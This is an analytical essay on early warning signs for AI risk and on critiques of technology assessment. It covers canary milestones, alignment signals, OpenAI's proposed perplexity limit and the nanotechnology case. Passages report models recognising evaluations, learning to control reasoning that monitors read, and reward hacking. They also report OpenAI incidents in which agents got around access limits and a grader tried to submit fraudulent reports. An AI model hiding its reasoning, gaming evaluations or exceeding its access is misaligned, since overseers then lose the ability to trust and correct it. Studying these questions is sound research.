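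In the Collingridge dilemma, waiting is a problem because people build industries and habits around a technology until it is hard to change. In the evidence dilemma, waiting can be a problem even if the technology is still easy to change, because the harm may come before the evidence of it. For example, a company can withdraw a model in a day, but someone may already have used it to make a pathogen. The evidence dilemma also starts again with each generation of models, whereas entrenchment builds up over years.

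Decision makers can ease the evidence dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would be enough for them to act. An early warning sign is an observable event, chosen in advance, that shows an important outcome has become more likely. Conditional trees can supply candidate signs, but an event that would greatly change a forecast may come too late to be a useful warning.

### What makes a good warning sign

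A candidate has to pass four tests:

- Lead time: the sign appears early enough for a response to work.
- False alarms: the sign seldom appears when the danger isn't coming.
- Resistance to gaming: neither a company nor an AI system can easily change the reading without changing the danger.
- Agreed response: somebody has committed to a particular action when the sign appears, and others can check that they took it.

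Even a fairly accurate sign produces many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous ability has a 5 percent chance of emerging next year, and the sign appears in 90 percent of the cases where the ability is coming and in 10 percent of the cases where it isn't. The chance of seeing the sign is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. Once the sign has appeared, the chance that the ability is coming is 0.045/0.14, or 32 percent, so about two alarms in three are false.

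Whether that is good enough depends on the response. A response is worthwhile if the probability of the danger times the loss the response would prevent exceeds its cost. If tighter security costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10, it is worthwhile above a probability of 10 percent, so the sign justifies it. A long pause that costs 5 and would prevent the same loss is worthwhile only above 50 percent, so it needs stronger evidence. A sign with many false alarms can therefore justify cheap measures but not expensive ones.

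### Milestones on which many others depend

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a three-step method for finding warning signs of major advances in AI. The paper calls these signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous air. The method starts once someone has chosen an event to watch for.

In the first step, experts name milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine learning researchers what their present methods can't do, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone. They advise against asking machine learning researchers directly what would lead to human-level AI, since few of them study that. In the second step, the experts draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. In the third,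 they look for the canaries, which are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that block the only route to something important.

Their two examples concern the manipulation of voters and AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically relevant tasks. For the second, they used interviews in which 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields had named the main limits of machine learning. The resulting list has 34 milestones, from grammar to common sense. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, to illustrate the method, and picked three canaries: abstract representation, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions.

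Flexible memory means storing knowledge so that a system can retrieve, reuse and update it. One arrow leads into it, from abstract representation, because a system must compress what it sees before storing it. Five arrows lead out, to things a system with flexible memory could do: reinterpret old data, learn from changing data, keep learning over time, draw analogies with earlier observations, and plan in settings where rewards come long after the actions that earn them.

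AI has since passed several of the 34 milestones. The clearest case is mathematical reasoning, which the list defines as developing proofs and following logical deduction. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). The table compares some of the milestones with the state of AI in late 2026.

| Milestone | Place in the causal graph | Late 2026 |
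|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Depends on abstract representation | Passed |
| Mathematical reasoning | Depends on abstract representation | Passed |
| Abstract representation | Canary | Probably passed, judging by the abilities that depend on it |
| Planning with slow or unclear rewards | Depends on flexible memory | Passed for some long software projects, weaker in everyday work |
| Flexible memory | Canary | Disputed |
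| Continual learning | Depends on flexible memory | Not passed, since models don't normally go on training as people use them |
| Conscious perception | On the list of 34 | No agreed test |

The two canaries in the table would have given little warning. Abstract representation is hidden inside a model, so observers mostly infer it from grammar or mathematics, the abilities it was supposed to predict. It is also unclear when AI would count as having flexible memory. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* listed memory and continuous learning among the things AI seemed to lack, but called this debatable because ChatGPT already had a form of memory. Little more than a year later, AI agents were working on software for days at a time. They can partly make up for a poor memory by writing notes to files and reading them later. The causal graph didn't include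 this workaround, so someone waiting for a breakthrough in memory could have missed the change in what agents could do.

Cremer and Whittlestone admit most of the method's weaknesses. A poorly understood milestone may consist of several smaller ones, and a newly discovered arrow in the causal graph can turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. The graph is also less reliable for broader events. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real ones, but grant that a wrong graph could draw attention away from something more important. A good graph could speed up the technology by showing researchers what to work on next. There may also be no time between a canary and the advances that follow it.

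They propose responding to a canary with a participatory assessment, in which the people most likely to be affected discuss what they want. Such a discussion takes time to organise, so it suits a sign that comes years ahead, but nobody has to act on the result. Concrete milestones are harder to game. A company can't fake a computer-checked proof, but it could plausibly claim or deny that its model has flexible memory. The method would probably work better if the milestones were narrower and each had a test and a date by which experts expect it to be reached.

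### Signs that alignment is easy or hard

Researchers disagree widely about how hard it will be to align very capable AI. Anthropic has written that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests evidence that could narrow this range. The paper is set in a scenario where the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches people in all cognitive areas, but the same evidence would be equally useful to a company.

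Hastings-Woodhouse names three problems to watch: deception, reward hacking (a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Alignment is probably hard if developers keep struggling to fix these, and probably easier if they find methods that reduce them and keep working reliably as models grow. Whether the methods keep working matters most, because one that works on a small model but fails on a large one is a bad sign.

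Jailbreaks seem the weakest of the three signs. A jailbroken model does what a user asks against its developer's wishes, which is better evidence about misuse than about whether the model has aims of its own. Reward hacking and deception are more relevant to that question.

Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. One would expect this pattern if alignment methods worked at larger scales, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that the models have also become more aware of being evaluated. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI investigators explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly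 able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

Tests that models cannot recognise could make the other signs of alignment much more informative. Suppose an assessor thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that test scores are 90 percent likely to fall if it is easy. If it is hard, they might still be 60 percent likely to fall, because larger models recognise more tests. Seeing the scores fall then raises the probability that alignment is easy from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If testers could rule out recognition, scores might be only 20 percent likely to fall in the hard case, and the same result would raise the probability to 82 percent.

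The evidence on reward hacking is less encouraging than the scores. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did, though those versions had received no safety training. The signs currently conflict, and the scores, which are more reassuring, are also easier for a model to distort.

An earlier sign might be whether models can control what they write while they reason. Many safety monitors read this written reasoning, so they would become less useful if models could leave things out of it at will. METR trained four models on a small number of examples in which they followed instructions about their reasoning. The average rate at which they followed such instructions in unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. That is still low enough to serve as an early sign, and developers could decide now at what rate they would stop relying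 on such monitors. IT之家 reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is already better at this than earlier models. However, a model that was hiding its reasoning might also hide its ability to do so.

### Perplexity as a proposed speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed an indicator for the whole industry. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, once it has finished pretraining (the first stage of training):

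loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token when predicting it. Better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so people also call the loss "log-perplexity". With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

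*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in writing. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read written reasoning. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed a series of such limits, each of which developers could pass only with adequate safeguards.

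#### What the acceleration means

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a fit of two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

At the 2022 to 2025 rate, going from 0.76 to a possible limit at 0.70 would take 0.06/0.022, or 2.7 years. At the new rate, the lead time would be less than five months. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a wave of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which could shorten that time further.

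A faster fall in loss could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but it could also have other causes. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of computing power at once, so the loss would fall steeply for a while without any help from AI. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

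The measurement could also mislead. OpenAI used a sample of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Publishing the same models' loss on other kinds of text would help settle the question.

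#### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家 gives the figures:

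| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from written reasoning. He had listed three other weaknesses: companies use different data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

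The omission can cause both false alarms and missed ones. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, capabilities sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. OpenAI's loss hardly moved during those years, so anyone watching only the loss would have seen a slowdown.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the remaining computing power into reinforcement learning. That would be worse than ordinary cheating, because reinforcement learning with faulty graders can teach a model to pursue high scores. The limit would then push companies towards the kind of training that most worries alignment researchers. In *The Case Against a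 Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) mentions another drawback that Anthropic raised. Companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, so progress would be faster than before once the limit ended.

These objections are convincing against using loss as the only measure, but Pachocki proposed it alongside "other measurements". Unlike most tests of AI, loss remains informative when models get every question right. A reasonable compromise would be to set limits on several measures and apply whichever limit a model reaches first. In the table, a rule of "loss below 0.89 or a score above 140" would have caught o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. Developers could still game a capability test by making their models do badly, so outsiders would need to supervise the test.

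Kaplan's alternatives include capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarises some figures of this kind that Anthropic had already published. Since August 2026, Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work and taken some part in more than 90 percent. Monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. The share of work led by Claude relates more directly than loss does to the danger that people will no longer control AI development. The blocking rate is hard to interpret, because it would be low if the agents behaved well or if the monitors missed problems.

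### Agreeing on the response

A sign is of little use if people start debating how to respond only after it appears. By then, they know what they would lose by stopping, and the company may have a rival close behind it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants two sets of thresholds. At the lower thresholds, technical staff must report what they have found, and at the higher ones, development or deployment must stop. The gap between them gives leaders time to investigate, and a false alarm at the lower thresholds leads only to a report.

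The paper also sets out when staff would have to report: at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability from an agreed list, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. OpenAI's own framework had set that factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, these factors would mean a new round of tests roughly every four, seven or nine months.

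In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line. They would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. This would produce false alarms, and a saboteur could abuse it, but an hour's pause would do little harm. However, the plan relies on a single government project with no domestic competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

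Anthropic's recent conduct shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a response. In November 2026 the company announced that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The article accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay to investors, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

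Outsiders could more easily check whether a sign had appeared. Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of the company's research, and METR had spent months investigating the company from inside. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared METR's findings with the threshold and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Kaplan's list of alternatives includes outside auditors who work inside AI companies. If they stayed on after a threshold had been crossed, they could also see whether the company kept its promises.

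## Do early assessments study the future, or present beliefs about it?

Auditors inside an AI company can observe whether its research has sped up, but not the loss of control that the speed-up might lead to, because that hasn't happened and may never happen. Every warning sign, scenario and conditional forecast for AI depends partly on what people today imagine. Some philosophers of technology conclude that assessors who think they are studying the future are mostly studying present ideas about it.

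### What an assessor can justify

In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, Grunwald sorts assessors' statements by whether anyone could show them to be true or false. The table applies his distinctions to AI.

| Kind of statement | Example from AI | Can anyone settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences that follow from the design | A developer can't recall a model's files after publishing them | Yes, in advance |
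| Whether a technology will achieve its purpose | Monitors that read written reasoning will catch most cheating | Experience can prove it wrong |
| How much people will want and use it | Most hospitals will use AI for diagnosis by 2030 | Only if the forecast itself doesn't change what people do |
| Side effects that depend on circumstances | Doctors who rely on AI will lose some of their skill | Not in advance, since it depends on other forecasts |
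| Results of an option that nobody chose | A six-month delay would have prevented an accident | Never |

Side effects that depend on circumstances usually matter most to a decision, and an assessor can't guarantee any statement about them. Grunwald argues that the assessor can't even reliably say how reliable such a statement is, because that estimate would be another forecast, whose reliability would also have to be forecast, and so on.

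Assessors can give reasons for their conclusions, so people who disagree can examine those reasons and decide how far to accept the conclusions. A fortune-teller may turn out to be right, but gives no reasons, so listeners can only believe or reject the prediction. Grunwald therefore wants assessors to work out the hypothetical consequences of particular decisions instead of trying to forecast how a whole technology will develop.

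The endless regress is less of a problem for short-term forecasts than he suggests, because other people can check them against what happens. The results of the 2022 tournament, for example, give readers some reason to think the superforecasters are too cautious about the speed of AI progress. Nobody has a similar record on human extinction, so readers have to judge those forecasts almost entirely by the quality of the reasons given for them.

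Grunwald also doubts that social development follows laws. To prove such a law, researchers would have to recreate the starting situation and get the same result, which they can't do with societies because people learn. METR found that AI's time horizon doubles every few months, which is a trend and not a law in this sense. A forecaster who extends it to 2030 should explain why its causes, such as growing investment, will persist.

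### How hermeneutic assessment works

Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, distinguish the "future present", the world as it will be at some later date, from "present futures", the images of the future that people hold now. Assessors can study only present futures. People build these images from today's knowledge, values and fears. Whether or not the images come true, they influence which research gets funded and which technologies governments restrict.

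Mehnert (2024), in *The Futures Circle*, lists questions that researchers put to such images. What are the hidden premises? Where does the vision come from, culturally and historically? How do people use it in public debate, and how does it differ from rival visions? Mehnert finds the full list overwhelming and arranges the work under three headings borrowed from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur:

- Prefiguration is the stock of beliefs and hopes that people bring to the vision. Visions of human enhancement, for example, often assume that a person is a kind of machine that engineers could upgrade.
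- Configuration is how someone has put the vision together as a story.
- Refiguration is what happens when an audience takes it up and acts on it.

A prediction about AI and energy shows what hermeneutic assessment adds. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that AI would need a lot of energy but that its contribution to climate solutions would far outweigh this. A conventional assessor would try to estimate both the energy use and the climate benefit. A hermeneutic assessor would first examine the belief behind the prediction, that climate change is mainly an engineering problem that an invention could solve. The assessor would then look at how the story is told, with definite energy use now followed by a larger benefit at some unspecified later date. Finally, the assessor would look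 at what the prediction does in practice. For example, it may help a company get permission for a data centre.

None of this shows whether Hassabis is right. His company's stake in the prediction doesn't make it false, and a government deciding about a data centre still needs the estimate. Hermeneutic assessment is more useful for finding what the estimate leaves out, such as who would build the inventions and what happens if they come too late.

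### Nordmann's "if and then"

The best-known attack on assessments of imagined futures came from a debate about nanotechnology. Ethicists were discussing whether people would have a right to technologies that made them immortal or connected their minds to machines, although nobody knew how to build either. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, found the same mistake throughout this debate. A speaker supposes that some development is possible ("if"), draws a consequence that demands attention now ("then"), and by the end of the sentence is treating the supposition as a fact.

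Nordmann's clearest example is immortality. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He calls this conditional "true and perfectly legitimate". But some enthusiasts drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing as an accomplice to murder, even though the doubt is about whether that condition will ever be met.

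Nordmann thinks such reasoning makes guesses look like foresight and wastes ethical concern, which he considers scarce, on remote possibilities while technologies already in use get too little. He also argues that nobody has a sound basis for judging a world where people themselves have changed. Today's values may no longer apply there, the idea of an unchanging human nature is hard to defend, and deciding for people who will think differently is paternalistic.

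He contrasts this with global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. When they heard that the Netherlands would be under water if the trend continued, they asked whether it would continue and how to stop it, and nobody wrote an ethics for life under water.

One passage Nordmann criticizes is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider that people might build it within 50 years. Nordmann replies that this argument treats uncertainty as a reason for belief and puts the burden of proof on the doubters.

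The example is less convincing now, because AI has passed many of the milestones that experts once listed on the way to human-level performance. Nordmann's point about the reasoning is still correct, since the same argument would have supported preparing for immortality in 2007. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility should be considered, which is more modest than Nordmann made it sound. Considering a possibility takes much less effort than preparing for it, so it requires much less evidence.

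### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academic papers make it seem plausible that AI could escape human control and destroy or subjugate humanity. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of peer-reviewed research, for papers that connected AI with terms such as "human extinction" and "catastrophic risk". They found 188 distinct papers and kept 110 after reading the abstracts. At least two of the three researchers then read each paper, using a shared list of questions, and they excluded 29 that didn't meet their criteria, leaving 81.

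They asked how the other 81 papers defined AI and its risks, how those papers dealt with time and probability, and which economic, material and political conditions they considered. Many papers presented AI as a rival that would overtake humans. A considerable proportion described out-of-control AI as conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without evidence that a machine could have such a mind. Papers very often gave dates and probabilities. One author, for instance, estimated a 5 percent chance of human-level AI within a few years and, much as Nordmann describes, took for granted that it would threaten humanity's existence as soon as anyone created it.

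Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and who owns the infrastructure. One exception argued that slower progress in hardware would hold back any runaway growth in machine intelligence. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that deserve priority from policymakers. The term comes from another writer, who used it for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. Bareis and colleagues also give readers a checklist, which includes whether an author switches from AI to a vaguer "AGI" partway through the argument and whether the author's organisation would benefit from the attention.

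The checklist is useful, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because people can argue badly for a plausible claim. Bareis and colleagues mostly report their results in words such as "many", so it is hard to tell how common each fault was. They acknowledge that the two databases miss some of the field's scientific views. Much alignment research is published in company reports and preprints, and the experiments on reward-seeking and blackmail appeared after the search.

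Their criticism about consciousness also applies to only some arguments for concern, because a model can rewrite a test to get a higher score whether or not it has any experiences. The criticism about missing conditions is stronger, though more recent work, such as Genewein and colleagues' list of bottlenecks, has done better on this point.

Heil had commented on Nordmann's paper before its publication, and Bareis and colleagues cite it, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

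### AlgorithmWatch on destiny and decimals

AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how algorithms affect people's rights, published a position paper with similar complaints in September 2025. In it, Loi and colleagues say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to how people argue about them.

One fault the paper identifies is technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course whatever people decide. One of its examples is Sam Altman's 2025 statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Once an audience accepts that such a system is coming, it debates how to align the system and stops asking whether anyone should build it. Alignment researchers can easily take the system's arrival as their starting point, so the warning to them is fair. The criticism is less fair to another of the paper's examples, in which the philosophers William MacAskill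 and Fin Moorhouse wrote that for business to go on as usual, current trends in AI would effectively have to "grind to a halt". They state the premise of their forecast openly, so a critic can dispute whether the trends will last.

The other main criticism is false precision. Expert polls about unprecedented events collect personal judgements, but people multiply the results as if they were measured frequencies. Suppose a health programme would save 5,000 lives, and a research project would lower the chance of human extinction by a tiny amount. The table shows the expected number of lives the research project would save.

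| Whose lives count | Chance falls by 1 in a million | Chance falls by 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today | 8,000 | 80 |
| A trillion people, including future generations | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The project does better than the health programme in three of the four cases. No evidence could show whether it lowers the risk by one in a million or one in 100 million, yet if only people alive today are counted, the choice depends entirely on which figure is right. If a trillion people are counted, the project does better with either figure. Loi and colleagues object that this arithmetic looks neutral but leaves out rights and dignity, which nobody can multiply. They also suspect that it favours dangers with short, simple causes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, but this is hard to model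 and gets less attention. They admit that nobody has yet tested for this bias.

The top left figure shows that someone who cares only about people alive today can still give extinction a high priority, so the case for studying it doesn't depend on trillions of imagined future people. AlgorithmWatch also has a stake in the argument, since it works on the present harms it wants others to attend to.

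### How much of the objection survives

An unlikely outcome can be worth studying if it would be severe enough. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) gives the example of large quantum computers, which don't exist yet but could break widely used encryption. Institutions are already preparing new kinds of encryption. De Jong thinks the severity may justify this early work, provided that expectations about the technology are realistic and well supported.

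Conditional forecasts also avoid the mistake Nordmann describes when forecasters report them in full. The hypothetical forecaster in the audit example gave a 20 percent chance that auditors would catch an AI system hiding its abilities, and a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if they did. That branch contributes 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percentage points, to the overall risk. Anyone who quotes only the 30 percent leaves out the condition. Scenarios make this omission easier, because readers of a vivid story without a probability may remember the ending and forget the premises. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies as long as writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

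The strongest reply is that some of the speculation has come true. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that, by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI systems doing things their developers had not authorised. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI often didn't discover or disclose them until months later. Some agents got around limits on what they could access. In some cases, an agent questioned in its written reasoning whether an action was ethical, then took it anyway. In one case, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

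Nobody can tell from these cases how common such behaviour is. OpenAI warned in September that its reports were individual instances and an initial set, not a full account, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company decides what to publish, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many times its agents had worked on comparable tasks. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. The delays are also informative, because Collingridge's remedy depends on people discovering mistakes quickly.

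Misaligned behaviour now resembles global warming in Nordmann's comparison, because people have observed it and can study its causes and try to reduce it without assuming a breakthrough. The claim that it will grow into a loss of human control still depends on further premises about capability, deployment and safeguards, and Nordmann is right that anyone who makes the claim should defend those premises.

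His argument about scarce attention is weaker when applied to alignment than to immortality, because a developer who stops graders from rewarding cheating improves today's products and may also make later systems safer. It is much stronger against work that helps only if a remote premise comes true, such as a detailed plan for sharing the wealth that superintelligence might create. His doubts about judging the future matter least for extinction, which nearly everyone already considers terrible, and more for futures in which AI has changed what people want.

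### Which stage has AI reached?

de Jong suggests that the critics and the forecasters are both right, but about different stages of a technology. She divides the ethics of new technology into two broad approaches. Outcomes-oriented ethics examines what a technology may do to people. Meaning-oriented ethics, which includes hermeneutic assessment, examines the visions and concepts through which people understand it. Her "ethics readiness" is how far a technology is ready for detailed ethical scrutiny. She ties it to the nine technology readiness levels that NASA developed and the European Commission also uses.

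| Readiness level | State of the technology | Approach that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic research, up to a proof of concept | Meaning-oriented |
| 4–6 | Testing and prototypes | Both, with outcomes becoming more important |
| 7–9 | Demonstration in real conditions, then general use | Mainly outcomes-oriented |

In her test case, quantum computing and communication are at the lowest levels of her scale, while quantum sensors are much closer to everyday use. She notes that the ethical debate seems to focus on the possible effects of quantum computers and neglect the sensors. By her scale, the sensors should get more attention than the computers, except perhaps for severe dangers such as broken encryption.

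Assessors also need to rate different kinds of general-purpose AI separately. Chatbots and coding assistants are at level 9, so assessors can measure their effects on jobs, learning and fraud. AI that runs most of a company's research is probably somewhere in the middle, since AI already leads part of the work at Anthropic. Superintelligence is at the bottom. A rating also depends on how broad a claim it covers, and the nine-level scale for AI that Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) propose in *RAIL* includes a rule about generality. The same model could be at level 9 for drafting letters and far lower as a replacement for any office worker.

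Two of de Jong's assumptions fit AI poorly. She expects uncertainty to shrink as a technology matures, but a product that a billion people use can gain an unforeseen ability with its next version. She also expects the study of visions to become less important once a technology is in use. But Bareis and colleagues point out that companies selling AI also promote stories about its future, and that these stories can raise the companies' value, so an assessor still has reason to examine them at level 9.

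A scale like this works best when a technology stays at the middle levels for years, because assessors can then start studying its outcomes before most people are exposed to them. An ability that improves as fast as METR's time horizon has could pass through those levels before a parliamentary office finishes its report. If such an ability could do severe harm, assessors should start studying its outcomes while it is still at the lowest levels, and state their premises each time they report a result.

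## How well have early assessments picked the questions that mattered?

When assessors have stated their premises, other people can come back years later and see how well they held up. Counting correct predictions isn't enough, because most assessments make few of them and give more space to questions that need research. Someone who looks back at an assessment should check four things:

- which of its questions proved important;
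- which turned out not to matter much;
- what the assessors missed;
- whether anyone acted on their advice.

Acting on warnings makes them harder to judge, because it can remove the evidence that they were right. Suppose assessors warn of ten dangers, six of them real, and precautions prevent four of the six. Only two dangers then cause harm, so anyone who counts only the harms will think that eight of the warnings were false alarms, when only four were. Economic forecasts have a similar problem, according to Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis*, because people may change what they do as soon as a forecast appears. If a central bank warns that inflation will persist, lenders may tighten credit before the bank raises its interest rate, which can help bring inflation down.

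Some evidence remains even when people take precautions, though. Experiments can show whether the danger could arise as the assessors described, and outcomes in places that ignored the warning can show what happens without precautions.

### Nanotechnology and the comparison with asbestos

Nanotechnology uses materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre. Britain's science and engineering academies assessed it in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) and called for immediate research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment.

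Much of the public argument at the time was about "grey goo", tiny machines that would copy themselves until they covered the planet. Some people wanted to halt the technology. The physicists in the academies' working group could assess grey goo from first principles. Medical hazards were harder to assess, because scientists knew little about how such small particles affect human cells. The group therefore looked to familiar materials that resembled the new ones, comparing roughly round nanoparticles with the particles in polluted air, and long, thin carbon nanotubes with asbestos fibres.

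In the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), people from science, industry and campaign groups described what had come of the assessment after five years. The comparison with asbestos had been very productive. Ken Donaldson, a toxicologist in Edinburgh, and his colleagues put carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and reported in 2008 that they caused asbestos-like damage, depending on the length of the tubes. Researchers then began to ask the same question about other long, thin particles. Donaldson did not consider the question settled, and the mouse experiment can't show whether workers breathe in enough nanotubes to fall ill.

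Other requests fared worse.

| What the academies asked for in 2004 | What had happened by 2009 |
|---|---|
| A research centre for the risks of nanoparticles | Britain still had none |
| No free nanoparticles in groundwater clean-ups until scientists knew more | Clean-up projects were releasing them at 45 sites around the world |
| Safety assessments and labels for consumer products | Neither was in place, according to David Santillo of Greenpeace |
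| Public debate before positions hardened | Britain had made a serious effort to consult the public |

The British government provided almost no new money for research on the hazards. The European Union paid for several programmes, and the scientists around the Edinburgh group started without dedicated funding, relying on experience and existing grants from their research on asbestos and air pollution. They could do this partly because the academies had asked a question that an experiment could address. Researchers made less progress on broader questions. Rob Aitken, who directed a nanotechnology safety organisation, complained that nobody yet knew what level of exposure was safe or had good methods for measuring nanotubes.

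The academies did not foresee that manufacturers would put tiny bacteria-killing silver particles into so many consumer products. The slow start on toxicity also affected the public discussion. The physicist Richard Jones observed that safety continued to dominate it and crowded out the technology's longer-term consequences.

Anthony Seaton, a doctor in the working group, had doubts about the size of its request. He pointed out that a panel on one subject will always ask for more research on that subject, without comparing it with the other work a funder could support. In his view, a medical funder would have ranked nanoparticles well below pandemics or diseases of the brain. A panel of alignment researchers could make the same mistake.

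By 2009 the new materials were not known to have harmed anyone. Perhaps they were not very dangerous at ordinary exposures. Perhaps the comparison with asbestos had worked as a warning, since Seaton says it alerted manufacturers and gave regulators a basis for advice. Or perhaps it was too early to tell, because asbestos takes decades to cause disease. The lack of victims therefore doesn't show whether the assessment was a false alarm or a success. The mouse experiments are better evidence, because careful handling in factories can't change their result.

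### The ozone layer and the dissenters

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collects cases in which people were slow to act on signs of danger. A chapter by the British scientist Joe Farman covers chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals long used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how these chemicals could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Some countries restricted their use in spray cans, but worldwide production continued. In 1985 Farman and two colleagues reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production.

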